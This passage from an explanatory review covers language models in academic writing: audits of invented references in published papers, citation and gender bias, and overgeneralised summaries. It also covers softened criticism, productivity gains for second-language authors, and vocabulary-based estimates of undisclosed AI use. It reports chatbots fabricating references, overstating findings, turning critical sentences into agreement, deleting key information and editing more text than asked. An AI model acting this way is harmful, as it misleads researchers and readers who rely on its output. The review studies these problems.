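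By the end of the audit, publishers had corrected or retracted about 45 of the affected papers and taken no action on the other 98.4%. Topaz told ThePrint that most people assume someone is checking, but that "actual action remains very rare". But many publishers probably did not know about the false references, because nobody had examined those papers before and some were only weeks old. The 98.4% is therefore better evidence of how seldom readers notice or report false references than of how publishers respond to reports. Researchers disagree about which of the papers deserve retraction.

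### Why the two audits differ so much

Put in the same unit, the results of the two audits are far apart.

| | Yin and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Invented references in PubMed Central | 0.27%, or one in 370 | 0.004%, or one in 24,000 |
| Period | August 2025 | January 2023 to February 2026 |
| References included | Academic references of every kind | Only those with a PMID |
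| What they counted | Excess of unmatched titles over the level before ChatGPT | Individual works found in no database |

The estimate by Yin and colleagues is about 65 times the average rate found by Topaz and colleagues, partly because that average includes 2023, when fabricated references were rare. At the end of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. They checked about 39 references per paper, so about 0.013% of those references were fabricated. That is three times their overall average but still about one-twentieth of the estimate by Yin and colleagues.

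Most of what remains probably comes from the references that Topaz and colleagues left out. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article argued that authors seldom supply PMIDs, and that publishers and PubMed Central add them with software that matches each reference to a record. The software should usually find no match for an invented work, so the reference gets no PMID and drops out of the audit. On this view, the 4,046 are largely cases in which the software attached the wrong record. The reader's own example, a 2025 materials-science article with at least nine invented references and authors such as "J. Doe", is not in PubMed Central, so it does not test the argument directly.

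The argument works arithmetically. Of 10,000 references from late 2025, 27 would be invented at the rate estimated by Yin and colleagues. About 7,700 would carry a PMID, and at Topaz's rate for that time about one of those would be invented. The other 26 would have to be among the 2,300 without a PMID, which is a little over 1% of them. That is high but plausible for the group where invented references would be expected.

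The methods also err in opposite directions. Topaz and colleagues called a reference fabricated only after it failed every filter and search, so they probably missed some. Yin and colleagues count any rise in the unmatched share after 2022, whether or not chatbots caused it.

Naddaf and Quill provide a third estimate, which does not depend on PMIDs or a baseline. Grounded AI ran its tool on more than 4,000 randomly chosen 2025 publications from five large publishers and ranked them by how suspicious their references looked. *Nature*'s reporters then checked the top 100 by hand. They found that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, 22 had only genuine references, and 13 remained unclear. The 65 make up about 1.6% of the sample, compared with 0.22% (one in 458) in Topaz's audit for the same year. Yin and colleagues estimate that the share of affected papers rose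 by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection.

The three samples cover different journals and fields, but the hand-checked one is much closer to the result of Yin and colleagues. The figure from *The Lancet* is best read as a minimum. If 1.6% of the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025 were affected, that would be more than 110,000 publications. Sampling error alone means the number could be anywhere from about 90,000 to 145,000. The estimate may also be too low, because the reporters stopped at 100 papers although the tool had flagged a few hundred more, and because large publishers have more resources to check references than small ones.

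### Computer science conferences

Several teams have audited computer science conferences, where researchers in the field publish much of their work. Xu and colleagues confirmed by hand 739 invalid references in 604 (1.07%) of 56,381 papers from eight conferences on artificial intelligence and computer security between 2020 and 2025. The yearly share of affected papers averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61% in 2025.

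The rate was already 0.89% before 2025. For most of those years few authors had a chatbot, yet papers still contained untraceable references, probably because authors miscopied titles. The rise of 0.72 points in 2025 therefore better indicates what changed than the full 2025 rate of 1.61%.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) studied papers from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences on language processing. According to Naddaf and Quill, the three examined nearly 18,000 papers and found at least one potentially invented reference in about 0.3% of those from 2024 and 2.6% of those from 2025. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, says half of the nearly 300 affected papers came from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference in the set. Another team found suspect references in 2–6% of papers at four other 2025 conferences, using a looser test that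 included references with rephrased titles. These 2025 rates are somewhat higher than the 1.6% in Naddaf and Quill's sample from all fields, and computer scientists took up language models early.

Invented references also appear in conference submissions. The company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning meeting, and flagged 9,000 of them, in about 1,000 manuscripts, for people to check. The organisers rejected the manuscripts confirmed to contain invented references but would not say how many there were.

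The survey by Xu and colleagues helps explain why such references survive. Of the researchers surveyed, 87.2% used AI tools in their work, and many admitted to pasting in reference entries without checking them. Although 74.5% considered peer review ineffective at catching citation errors, many still relied on it to stop false references.

### How far AI is the cause

The audits show that references to non-existent works have become much more common since 2023, but they do not establish the cause. Topaz and colleagues acknowledged this, and listed paper mills, intentional misconduct and changes in which journals PubMed Central indexes as possible causes besides uncritical use of AI. These explanations overlap, since a paper mill may well use a chatbot. Topaz told Fortune (2026) that AI had not generated all of the false references, but that the increase went "vertical" in 2024, soon after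 AI tools came into wide use.

The timing is roughly consistent with AI being the cause. In both audits, the steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a submission. But Yin and colleagues found a similar delay in preprints, which appear within days, so publishing time can't fully explain it. They suggest that researchers first used chatbots for wording and turned to them for references only when AI search tools and research assistants arrived. That is plausible, but neither team has data on which tools researchers used.

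Yin and colleagues also estimated how much of the writing in arXiv abstracts came from language models and compared this with the rate of invented references in each subfield. The correlation was 0.44, so estimated AI use accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Individual papers with more AI-like prose also had more invented references. This is the strongest statistical evidence that AI is a cause, but hurried authors may both use chatbots for their prose and copy references carelessly.

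Grounded AI reports that citation errors in 2025 are of a different kind from those its staff found before language models became widespread. To learn what AI errors look like, the company had two models write 20,000 artificial papers. It then ranked real papers partly by how closely their errors resembled those in the artificial ones. Because the tool selected for this resemblance, the 65 papers that *Nature* confirmed are not independent evidence that AI was responsible.

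Some invented references are older than ChatGPT. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced a non-existent work, attributed to two real education researchers, to papers dated 2019 and 2021. Google Scholar creates an entry for any work it finds in a reference list, even if it has never located the work itself, so an author who searches there can find an invented reference and cite it without using a chatbot. Yin and colleagues found that entries for non-existent publications have multiplied since 2024. These entries make false references easier to copy and harder to check.

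The author's explanation, as in the PNAS case, remains the best evidence of what went wrong in a particular paper, but few of the papers in the audits have one. The numbers also lag behind the technology, because papers that appeared in early 2026 were mostly written during 2025 with the models of that time. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave recent models the prompts that Walters and Wilder had used to measure a 55% fabrication rate for GPT-3.5. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references, though some other models still did.

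If authors switch to the better models, new papers may cite fewer non-existent works. The false references already in print will stay until publishers correct them. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the larger problem is AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete but not wholly invented. Neither large audit counted such citations.

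## Bias in what chatbots write and whom they cite

A reference list can misrepresent a field even if every work on it is real. Early editorials on ChatGPT often warned of bias, but they used the word for several different worries. A chatbot might favour some works and authors over others, distort the findings it summarises, or make researchers from different backgrounds write alike. Human authors also favour famous authors, overstate results and imitate one another, so a test of chatbot bias means little unless it includes a comparison with human writing.

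### Works that are already famous

Researchers tend to cite works that others have already cited, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot adds to this effect. They used 10,000 papers published in leading journals between 1999 and 2021. For each one, they gave GPT-4o, without web search, the title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked for the same number of references as the paper had.

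About 43% of GPT-4o's references matched a real work. Of these, around 90% were among the most-cited tenth in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%. This top 1% share was more than twice that in the papers' own reference lists, which implies that less than about a third of the human authors' references were in the top 1%. Human authors therefore also favour famous work heavily, but less than GPT-4o did.

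Some of this bias might be because models garble obscure references more often than famous ones, and the garbled ones are excluded from the comparison as non-existent. The researchers allowed for this by comparing GPT-4o's real references with an equal number of the most-cited references from each paper's own list. GPT-4o's were still more highly cited. Its references also fitted the subject of each paper about as well as the authors' own choices, so a reader would see nothing odd in the list.

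Removing invented references does not remove the bias toward highly cited work. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, had GPT-4 suggest a work for each citation in the introductions of 166 machine-learning papers. The real works it suggested had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the works the papers cited. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors. They then told GPT-4 which of its references did not exist and asked for replacements. The share of real works rose from about 65% to 86%, but the new works had nearly the same characteristics as the old ones.

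Naser found a similar pattern across ten models. The real works they named had median citation counts between 359 and 1,133, compared with 50 to 100 for their fields. Between 77% and 92% were free to read online, compared with 50–55% of the literature as a whole. Naser suggests that models learn more from papers whose full text is open, which would put fields that publish in subscription journals at a disadvantage.

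However, Naser's baseline is all published papers rather than the papers that researchers cite, so the figures don't show how much the models add to human citation habits. The lists of candidate papers that Naser supplied in some prompts may also have affected the results. Naser also reports a concentration among a few publishers, but gives no overall figure for it.

Later models show the same preference, but its size depends on why the author cites a work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, used 1,746 papers from 2025 conferences on language processing. They removed each sentence that contained a citation and had six models, including GPT-5.1, write a replacement with the same number of references. They gave the models the sentences on either side, the section heading, and the paper's title, venue and year. Another model then labelled every sentence, whether written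 by a person or a model, as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or only mentioning it.

For supporting citations, some models chose works with three to four and a half times as many citations as those the human authors chose. The gap was much smaller for contrasting citations, and two models picked less-cited works than the authors did. Human authors mostly argue with recent work, but the models' contrasting citations were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the authors' own. GPT-4o didn't favour older work in another test, where the real works it named for the 10,000 papers had the same median publication year as the authors' references.

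Chatbots' tendency to cite famous papers is well measured in single reference lists. The claim that it has made science as a whole more concentrated on those papers is an inference, because that depends on how many suggestions authors accept. Writers can counter the tendency by searching a database by date as well as relevance, and by looking through recent papers that cite the famous one, where any later criticism of it is also likely to appear.

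### Colleagues, prominent names and men

Liu and colleagues also traced who had published with whom, and found one human bias that the models do not share.

| | Human authors | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to the author's own work or a direct collaborator's | 7–10% | 0.5–1.6% |
| Sentences that support the cited work | 21% | 20–41% |
| Sentences that contrast with the cited work | 19% | 11–17% |

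The gap in the first row arises partly because the models were not given the name of the paper's author, so they could not deliberately cite that person. But in the test on 10,000 papers, GPT-4o was given the authors' names and still suggested fewer of their own works than they had cited. The first row covers only the minority of citations whose authors the researchers could connect through shared publications.

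Citing friends less may introduce an author to unfamiliar work, but a paper that continues the same group's earlier study often has to cite it. A writer who uses a chatbot's list should check that it includes the project's own earlier papers.

Invented references also credit real people. Yin and colleagues, whose audit compared unmatched references with the level before ChatGPT, matched author names in arXiv reference lists to real researchers. Invented references were 22.2% less likely than real ones to name an identifiable researcher. The identifiable researchers they did name had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references.

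The invented references also named men more often, by 6.4 percentage points, or 7.6% in relative terms. Yin and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. The figures imply that about 84% of the authors in the real references had male names, compared with about 91% in the invented ones, so human authors in these fields already cite mostly men.

In papers with invented references, the real references also leaned towards productive and highly cited authors, compared with those in papers from the same month and subfield with reference lists of the same length. If the chatbots that invented some references also suggested many of the real ones, their effect on who gets credit extends far beyond the invented references. But the comparison did not match papers on their authors' experience. Newcomers write a disproportionate share of the papers with invented references, and they may cite well-known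 authors more often even without a chatbot.

The evidence on gender is mixed. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises earlier studies that found biases of gender, ethnicity and country to be weaker in the models' references than in real ones, or even slightly corrected. Those studies examined recommended works, while Yin and colleagues examined the names attached to works that don't exist, so both findings could be right. Writers can do little about invented references except delete them. When looking for real ones, it helps to search by topic and method before looking at the authors.

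### Research about poorer countries

Chatbots also give worse references for some parts of the world. Kim, Kipchumba and Min (2025), in *Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication*, asked four models for 20 journal articles at a time on how people seek and use information in each of ten countries. They then checked the DOIs of the 3,451 references against Crossref. About half of the DOIs were invalid for rich countries such as the United Kingdom and South Korea. Over 80% were invalid for India, Kenya and Bangladesh, and one Google model's rate for Bangladesh was close to 100%.

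An invalid DOI does not prove that the article is invented. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References*, Mugaanyi, Cai and colleagues (2024) looked up the articles and DOIs that GPT-3.5 gave in a small test. The works existed about equally often in the natural sciences (73%) and the humanities (77%), but the DOI was correct for 33% of the references in the sciences and only 9% in the humanities. They note that humanities publishers adopted DOIs more slowly. Journals in poorer countries may also have been slower to adopt them. Kim and colleagues cite a check of a Kenyan eye journal in which 45% of references had no DOI.

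The result therefore shows that a reader will struggle to trace such references, but not how many of the works are fictitious. The study covers only one subject and no country that the World Bank classes as low-income. The theory of why models invent references would predict a real difference between countries, because fewer papers exist on how people in Bangladesh look for information than on how Americans do. The study also has no human baseline. A librarian given the same request might not find 20 articles for every country, but could say so.

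For topics like these, writers do better to start with regional indexes and national journals than with a chatbot's list. Checking citations against their sources also helps. Naser's paper on false references, for example, credits the finding about poorer countries to Mugaanyi and colleagues, who compared disciplines, not countries.

### Summaries that claim too much

A chatbot's summary can also be biased if it reports a finding but leaves out the limits within which it holds. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested for this in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, using 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals.

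They classed a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without a number, put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Suppose 58 of 100 women under 40 in a trial slept better after taking a drug. "The drug improves sleep" leaves out the number and the age limit and puts the result in the present tense. "Doctors should offer the drug to poor sleepers" adds a recommendation that the researchers may have deliberately avoided.

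Of the 200 original human-written abstracts, 54% already contained a broad conclusion. Only 20% of the medical abstracts did, and this lower baseline makes the models' effect easier to see. The table gives the share of summaries of the 100 medical abstracts that contained a broad conclusion under each of three kinds of prompt.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
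| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |

Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones, though this varied by company. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, whereas the odds of a broad conclusion were about 39 times higher for one of Meta's Llama models.

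Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with the short digests of clinical articles that expert writers produce for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The digests did not contain significantly more broad conclusions than the articles. The models' summaries of the same articles were "nearly five times more likely" than the digests to contain them. That figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the frequencies. If 30% of the digests had a broad conclusion, for instance, about 68% of the models' summaries would have one, a little over twice as many.

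A summary that draws a broader conclusion than the original is not always wrong. The researchers measured whether the summary went further than the original, not whether the evidence justified the wider claim, and many review articles state well-established results in the present tense. Still, someone who asked only for a summary would want to know that it claimed more than the original. The models tested date from early 2025 or before and are several generations behind those now on sale. Newer versions did worse in this test, so later models may not be better.

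One remedy that worked was lowering the chatbot's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks a less likely token. At a temperature of zero, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Ordinary chat windows don't usually offer this setting, but programmers can change it through the model's programming interface. Other writers can compare each summary with the paper's results section and restore the number of participants, the group studied and the past tense. They should also delete any recommendation that isn't in the paper.

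Chatbots may also present retracted or superseded studies as sound. Thousands of texts may treat a famous paper as sound while only a few mention its retraction, so a model that writes from its training alone, without looking up sources, would tend to present the paper as sound. This is an inference from how models learn, not a measurement. PubMed marks retracted articles, so a writer can check for retractions while looking up the reference.

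### Criticism that becomes agreement

Liu and colleagues' models were also less critical of the cited work than the human authors were. Where the human author had written a critical sentence, the models wrote a critical one in only 35–51% of cases and a supportive one in 13–31%. Where the human author had written a supportive sentence, the models wrote a critical one in 4–8% of cases.

The gap was clearest in discussion sections, where authors compare their findings with other people's. Human authors were more critical there than in the average section, but all six models were less critical than their own average. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search barely changed its tone, so finding more papers does not seem to solve the problem.

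The labels came from a language model, which might rate typical chatbot phrasing as friendlier than a person would. But a second model labelled even fewer sentences as critical, and three human annotators saw the same trend. A more serious limitation is that the chatbots had only a few lines of context. Without an author's results, a chatbot can't easily explain why they contradict an earlier study. The researchers suggest that the chatbots' habit of agreeing with users may also contribute, but they did not test this.

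The experiment measured sentences that models wrote from scratch. A chatbot asked to polish an existing paragraph may plausibly soften its criticism in the same way, but this is an inference. The safest course is for authors to write their own sentences disagreeing with other studies and, after any rewording by a chatbot, to compare the two versions. This would let them check that "Unlike the earlier trial, we found no benefit" has not become "Our findings build on the earlier trial".

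### Sameness of style

Chatbots write likely continuations of text, so they tend towards common phrasing, and authors who accept their rewording will probably sound more alike. A direct test would give writers from different backgrounds the same task, with and without AI suggestions, and measure whether the suggestions made their texts more similar. The experiments on citations and summaries offer only indirect evidence.

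Liu and colleagues studied six models from six companies. All were less critical than the human authors, and five were more supportive, so switching to another company's chatbot would not necessarily restore an author's own way of arguing. Chatbot summaries can also lose what distinguishes one study from another. In the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee studied, the most frequent change was from a statement with numbers to one about a whole category, so two careful studies with different samples can be summarized in nearly the same sentence.

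The models' reference lists were less uniform. Naser compared the titles that each pair of models named and found that most pairs shared 15–25% of their combined titles, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54%. Without a comparable figure for human researchers, it is impossible to tell whether the models' lists overlap more than those of two colleagues would.

Academic prose was fairly uniform before chatbots because journals impose a structure and a house style. Many authors who write in a second language use a chatbot to get that standard style. Meaning is lost when the rewording also removes a hedge, an unusual argument or a local term that has no exact English equivalent.

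Authors can limit this by asking for a list of corrections instead of a rewritten paragraph, then accepting only those that fix an error. If they want a full rewrite, they can compare it with the original and restore any term, qualification or objection that has disappeared.

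## Measured benefits for people who write papers

Many researchers ask a chatbot to correct their English because weak English slows their work and sometimes keeps a paper from being published. Researchers have begun to use experiments and large counts of papers to find out whether a chatbot can safely reduce these problems.

### The cost of writing in a second language

Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023), in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, surveyed 908 environmental scientists from eight countries in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and asked how long they had taken to draft their latest paper in English. Among scientists with only one paper in English, those from countries with moderate English proficiency, such as Spain, typically took 51% longer than native speakers. Those from countries with low proficiency, such as Japan, took 30% longer.

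More than a third of both groups of non-native English speakers had had a paper rejected because of its English, compared with 14% of native speakers. About 43% said journals often or always asked them to improve their English during revision, compared with 3% of native speakers.

These figures depend on respondents' memories, and an author can't always know why an editor rejected a paper. The survey also missed people who had already left research, perhaps because of the language barrier. Some of the figures have since been misquoted. For example, *Science over language*, an article on language bias in publishing, gives the 51% figure for countries with low English proficiency, but that figure belongs to the moderate group.

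A professional editor can help researchers who can afford one. August, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?*, cite a survey of early-career researchers in Colombia in which 59% had paid for editing, and premium editing cost nearly half their average salary. In Amano and colleagues' survey, researchers from Bangladesh and Nepal mostly had neither a paid editor nor a colleague to check their English. An author without an editor may use GPT-4 instead, as in *Author's Response to Peer Reviews*, published with a paper on a medical web application. The author used it to revise the paper after a reviewer criticized the writing, because he or she could not afford an editor and was applying for a waiver of the publication fee.

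One argument for allowing chatbots to edit papers is fairness. Journals are supposed to judge the science, and they have long accepted papers polished by paid editors. Banning chatbots for the same job would mainly affect authors who cannot pay an editor. Poor English can also lower a reviewer's opinion of the research. *Linguistic bias and the hidden costs of science lost in translation* describes a manuscript that three reviewers considered potentially transformative, although some reviewers called it "basically unreadable". Reviewers could be more tolerant, but authors can't control that. Amano and colleagues concluded that journals and universities should allow appropriate use of AI for proofreading. The fairness argument holds only if the chatbot's edits are good enough and the author can catch the bad ones.

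### An early experiment with office writing

In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers, two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as press releases, short reports and delicate emails. For the second task, a randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the texts without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

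The group without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average. The group with it took 11 minutes less, or about 40%, and received grades 18% higher. With ChatGPT, people who had done badly on the first task gained one or two points on a seven-point scale, while those who had done well kept their grades and saved about ten minutes. The larger grade gains for weaker writers support the fairness argument.

However, the tasks did not require precise facts. A third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first answer unchanged. Most of those who edited it spent only a few minutes, and the time they spent made no difference to their grades. A researcher who worked this way on a paper would publish anything the chatbot had invented. Noy and Zhang expected fact-checking to reduce the time saved in real work. The OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025), which draws on later experiments,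 reports that the gains depend on users' expertise and ability to judge the output.

### Experiments with scientific text

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with the abstracts of 45 computer science papers from 2024 conferences. GPT-4o wrote a second abstract for each paper. Then 297 people with a background in computer science each edited three abstracts, either the published ones or GPT-4o's. They could earn a bonus if reviewers accepted the result. Three reviewers, who did not know where the draft had come from, compared each edited version with the published abstract and decided by majority.

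| Draft the author received | Was the author told its origin? | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Published abstract | No | 73.0% |
| Published abstract | Yes | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o's abstract | No | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o's abstract | Yes | 77.3% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. With about 220 abstracts in each group, the trial could not detect small effects. When authors did not know a draft's origin, the result is compatible with GPT-4o's drafts doing anywhere from about 11 points worse to 6 points better. Still, GPT-4o's drafts were competing with abstracts already published at leading conferences, and authors changed GPT-4o's drafts less, by about 245 characters compared with 310 for the published abstracts. Hazra and colleagues did not compare how long authors spent on each kind of draft. Nearly nine in ten authors spoke English as their first language, so the trial can't show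 how much a chatbot helps people who don't.

Newer models also did well at writing medical abstracts. In *Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote abstracts for 15 published urology studies. Eight urologists rated these 45 abstracts and the 15 originals without knowing which were which. Only GPT-5.5's abstracts scored lower than the originals for quality, and credibility ratings did not differ. But the urologists didn't check the abstracts against the full studies, so a high rating doesn't show that an abstract reported its study correctly.

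Abiola, Nepogodiev and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, measured the completeness of 651 abstracts of surgical trials on a 25-point scale based on the standard checklist for reporting trials. The original abstracts averaged 9.1 points. GPT-4o rewrote them from the full papers, with instructions not to invent anything, and the 250-word versions averaged 16.5. The score for reporting harms rose from 37% of the maximum to 80%. GPT-4o also did the scoring, and its agreement with experts on 20 abstracts was only moderate to good. The scale doesn't measure whether the reported details are correct, so someone still has to check them.

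Abiola and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that is closer to how most authors work. Researchers asked GPT-4 to improve their own conference abstracts, and raters scored its versions below the originals. Versions in which the researchers accepted only some of GPT-4's changes scored highest.

Authors with rough drafts have much more to gain from AI editing than those whose drafts already read well. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 edit both sets of abstracts from the computer science trial, and scored the results with automatic measures of style. The weaker half rose from about the 27th percentile to the 47th on average. The stronger half gained little, and its scores for coherence (how well sentences connect) fell by about 14 points. A model that rewrites everything in one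 standard style would produce much of this pattern. The models also tended to change more text than the researchers had asked them to.

August and colleagues tested language editing for the kind of authors the fairness argument is about. They gave eight paragraphs from two draft papers by Ugandan researchers to a professional copyeditor, the free version of the writing software Grammarly and a version of GPT-4o. The table shows how the researchers judged the readability of the edits.

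| Editor | Edits | Improved the text | Neutral | Made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 51 | 20 | 12 |
| Copyeditor | 21 | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| Grammarly | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

GPT-4o made more than twice as many useful changes as the copyeditor, but an author had to pick them out from 32 others that were useless or harmful. It also deleted ten pieces of key information from one paper, including citations. It was prompted to flag unclear passages instead of rewriting them, but it flagged none, while the copyeditor flagged seven. The sample is very small, and several of the researchers work for the training programme that employs the copyeditor. Even so, the result shows a weakness in the fairness argument, because authors who know the least English are also the least able to notice when a change makes their text worse.

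### Output after authors begin to use language models

Experiments with abstracts can't show whether researchers finish more papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied preprints posted on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN up to mid-2024. They built a detector by comparing the words in abstracts from before 2023 with the words in GPT-3.5's rewrites of them. They treated an author's first flagged paper as the start of that author's use of a language model, then compared the change in the author's monthly output with the change among similar authors who had not started.

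If the flagged authors went from 1 paper a year to 1.8, and the comparison authors from 1 to 1.2, the estimated gain would be 50%, because 1.8 is 50% more than 1.2. The table gives the actual estimates.

| Collection | All authors | Asian names, institutions in Asia | Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% | 37.7% | 23.7% |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 89.3% | 40.0% |
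| SSRN | 59.8% | 88.9% | 46.2% |

Names and institutions only roughly indicate an author's first language, but the larger gains among authors in Asia are what one would expect if chatbots make writing in English easier.

The comparison does not prove that chatbots caused the gains. Authors choose when to start using one, and somebody with three finished projects to write up has more reason to try it and would post more papers anyway. An author's starting date can also only come from a posted paper, so it tends to fall in a busy period. The detector can't identify which co-author used the chatbot, and it misses people who edit its text heavily. Those people are counted in the comparison group, which probably makes the estimates too low. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Busy periods would inflate the figures for every group, so the gap between groups is better evidence than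 the totals, though authors in Asia may have had other reasons to post more.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that authors' reference lists did not narrow after they began using language models. These authors cited slightly newer and slightly less-cited works, and 11.9% more books. The tests in which chatbots favoured famous papers recorded only what a model suggests, whereas these lists also reflect what authors found themselves and chose to keep.

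### More papers and better papers

More papers do not necessarily mean more knowledge, and Kusumegi and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They measured the complexity of each abstract's prose by the length of its sentences and words. Among preprints since 2023 that the detector did not flag, those with more complex prose were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among flagged preprints, those with more complex prose were less likely to have done so. The relationship was also reversed in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

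Polished, complex prose used to be a rough sign of a careful author, but it no longer is, because an author with weak results can now write as impressively as one with strong results. This does not mean that a chatbot made any particular paper worse. The most complex flagged papers may also be those whose authors delegated the most, and reviewers may mark down phrases they associate with chatbots. *Science* published the results in December 2025, but the papers were written when models were much weaker.

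*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, concludes that AI-assisted writing is not simply a marker of lower quality. Both findings can be true, because authors use chatbots on good papers as well as poor ones. Editors who can no longer judge a paper by its prose may rely more on the author's reputation or university. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that this would disadvantage the researchers whom chatbots have helped.

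### Checking time and fading skill

Another objection is that checking uses up the time saved. None of these studies timed authors through a whole paper, including the checks. The rise in authors' output doesn't rule out this objection, because some authors skip the checks, as the invented references in published papers show.

Checking a chatbot's language edits takes a manageable amount of time. August and colleagues needed about 30 minutes per paper to produce a document that showed GPT-4o's changes, while the copyeditor needed about four hours to edit each paper. The author must then review the changes. At the rate in their test, a paper of 30 paragraphs would have about 300 readability edits, which would take about 100 minutes to review at 20 seconds each. When a chatbot drafts text from scratch, the author must also check every fact and read every cited work, which could easily take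 up all the time saved.

There is less evidence on whether writers lose skill. Pu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT and generative AI are revolutionizing the scientific community*, warn that heavy reliance may weaken independent thinking, but they offer no data. Liu and colleagues called for long-term studies of the effect on research. The computer science trial gives one reason for concern. When authors did not know the source of a draft, those with doctorates edited GPT-4o's abstracts more heavily than human-written ones, while less experienced authors edited them less and so got less practice at revising.

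In Amano and colleagues' survey, second-language authors took longer to write papers than native speakers, but the difference disappeared among those who had published many papers. If practice explains this, a chatbot may deprive beginners of useful practice. If the slower writers have left research, as Amano and colleagues suspect, help at the start could keep some of them in it.

Authors can also ask a chatbot to criticise a draft and then rewrite it themselves, which gives them more practice at writing than having the chatbot rewrite it. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports substantial overlap between a language model's comments on papers and those of human reviewers, and researchers who tried the system found it useful. Such comments may help researchers most if they have few colleagues to read their drafts.

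## Undisclosed use and the attempts to measure it

Very few researchers say that they used a language model, so Kusumegi and colleagues had to infer it from the wording of abstracts. This also makes it hard to measure how common the practice is. Journals can ask authors, pollsters can survey them anonymously, and analysts can search papers for words that chatbots overuse, but the results differ widely. For biomedical papers in 2024, the lowest figure is the 5.7% of authors who disclosed AI use to one group of journals, and the highest is an estimated 52% of papers with traces of it.

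### Counting words that became too common

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method from research on the COVID-19 pandemic. Epidemiologists had estimated the death toll by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak and colleagues applied this method to the words in 15.1 million English abstracts in PubMed. For each word, they took the share of abstracts that contained it in 2021 and 2022 and extended the trend in a straight line to 2024 to estimate the share expected if nobody had used a chatbot.

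Suppose a word is expected to appear in 0.1% of abstracts but appears in 2%. Of every 10,000 abstracts, 200 contain it instead of the expected 10. If chatbots account for the extra 190, they were used on at least 1.9% of abstracts. This is a minimum because a chatbot can rewrite an abstract without using that word.

Even a large relative increase in a rare word accounts for few papers. "Delves" was 28 times as common in 2024 as the trend line predicted, but it had been so rare that the extra abstracts were a small share of the total. "Potential" was already common, and the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. That increase alone implies that at least 5.2% of abstracts were processed with a chatbot.

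Adding up the results for several words would count some abstracts twice, so the researchers counted the abstracts that contained at least one word from a list and compared that share with the expected one. A list of 291 rarer words gave a minimum of 13.6%, and a separate list of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "within", gave 13.4%. They averaged the two and reported that chatbots had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. PubMed adds about 1.5 million papers a year, so this share amounts to at least 200,000.

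The kinds of words that became more common suggest that chatbots were the cause. During the pandemic, nearly all the words that suddenly became common were about the subject, such as "lockdown" and "remdesivir". In 2024 nearly all were matters of style, and two thirds of the 379 style words were verbs. A new research topic would not make authors in unrelated fields start writing "underscores". The change in vocabulary was also larger than during the pandemic. At their peak in 2021, four COVID terms appeared in 6.9% more abstracts than expected, about half the figure for chatbot words in 2024.

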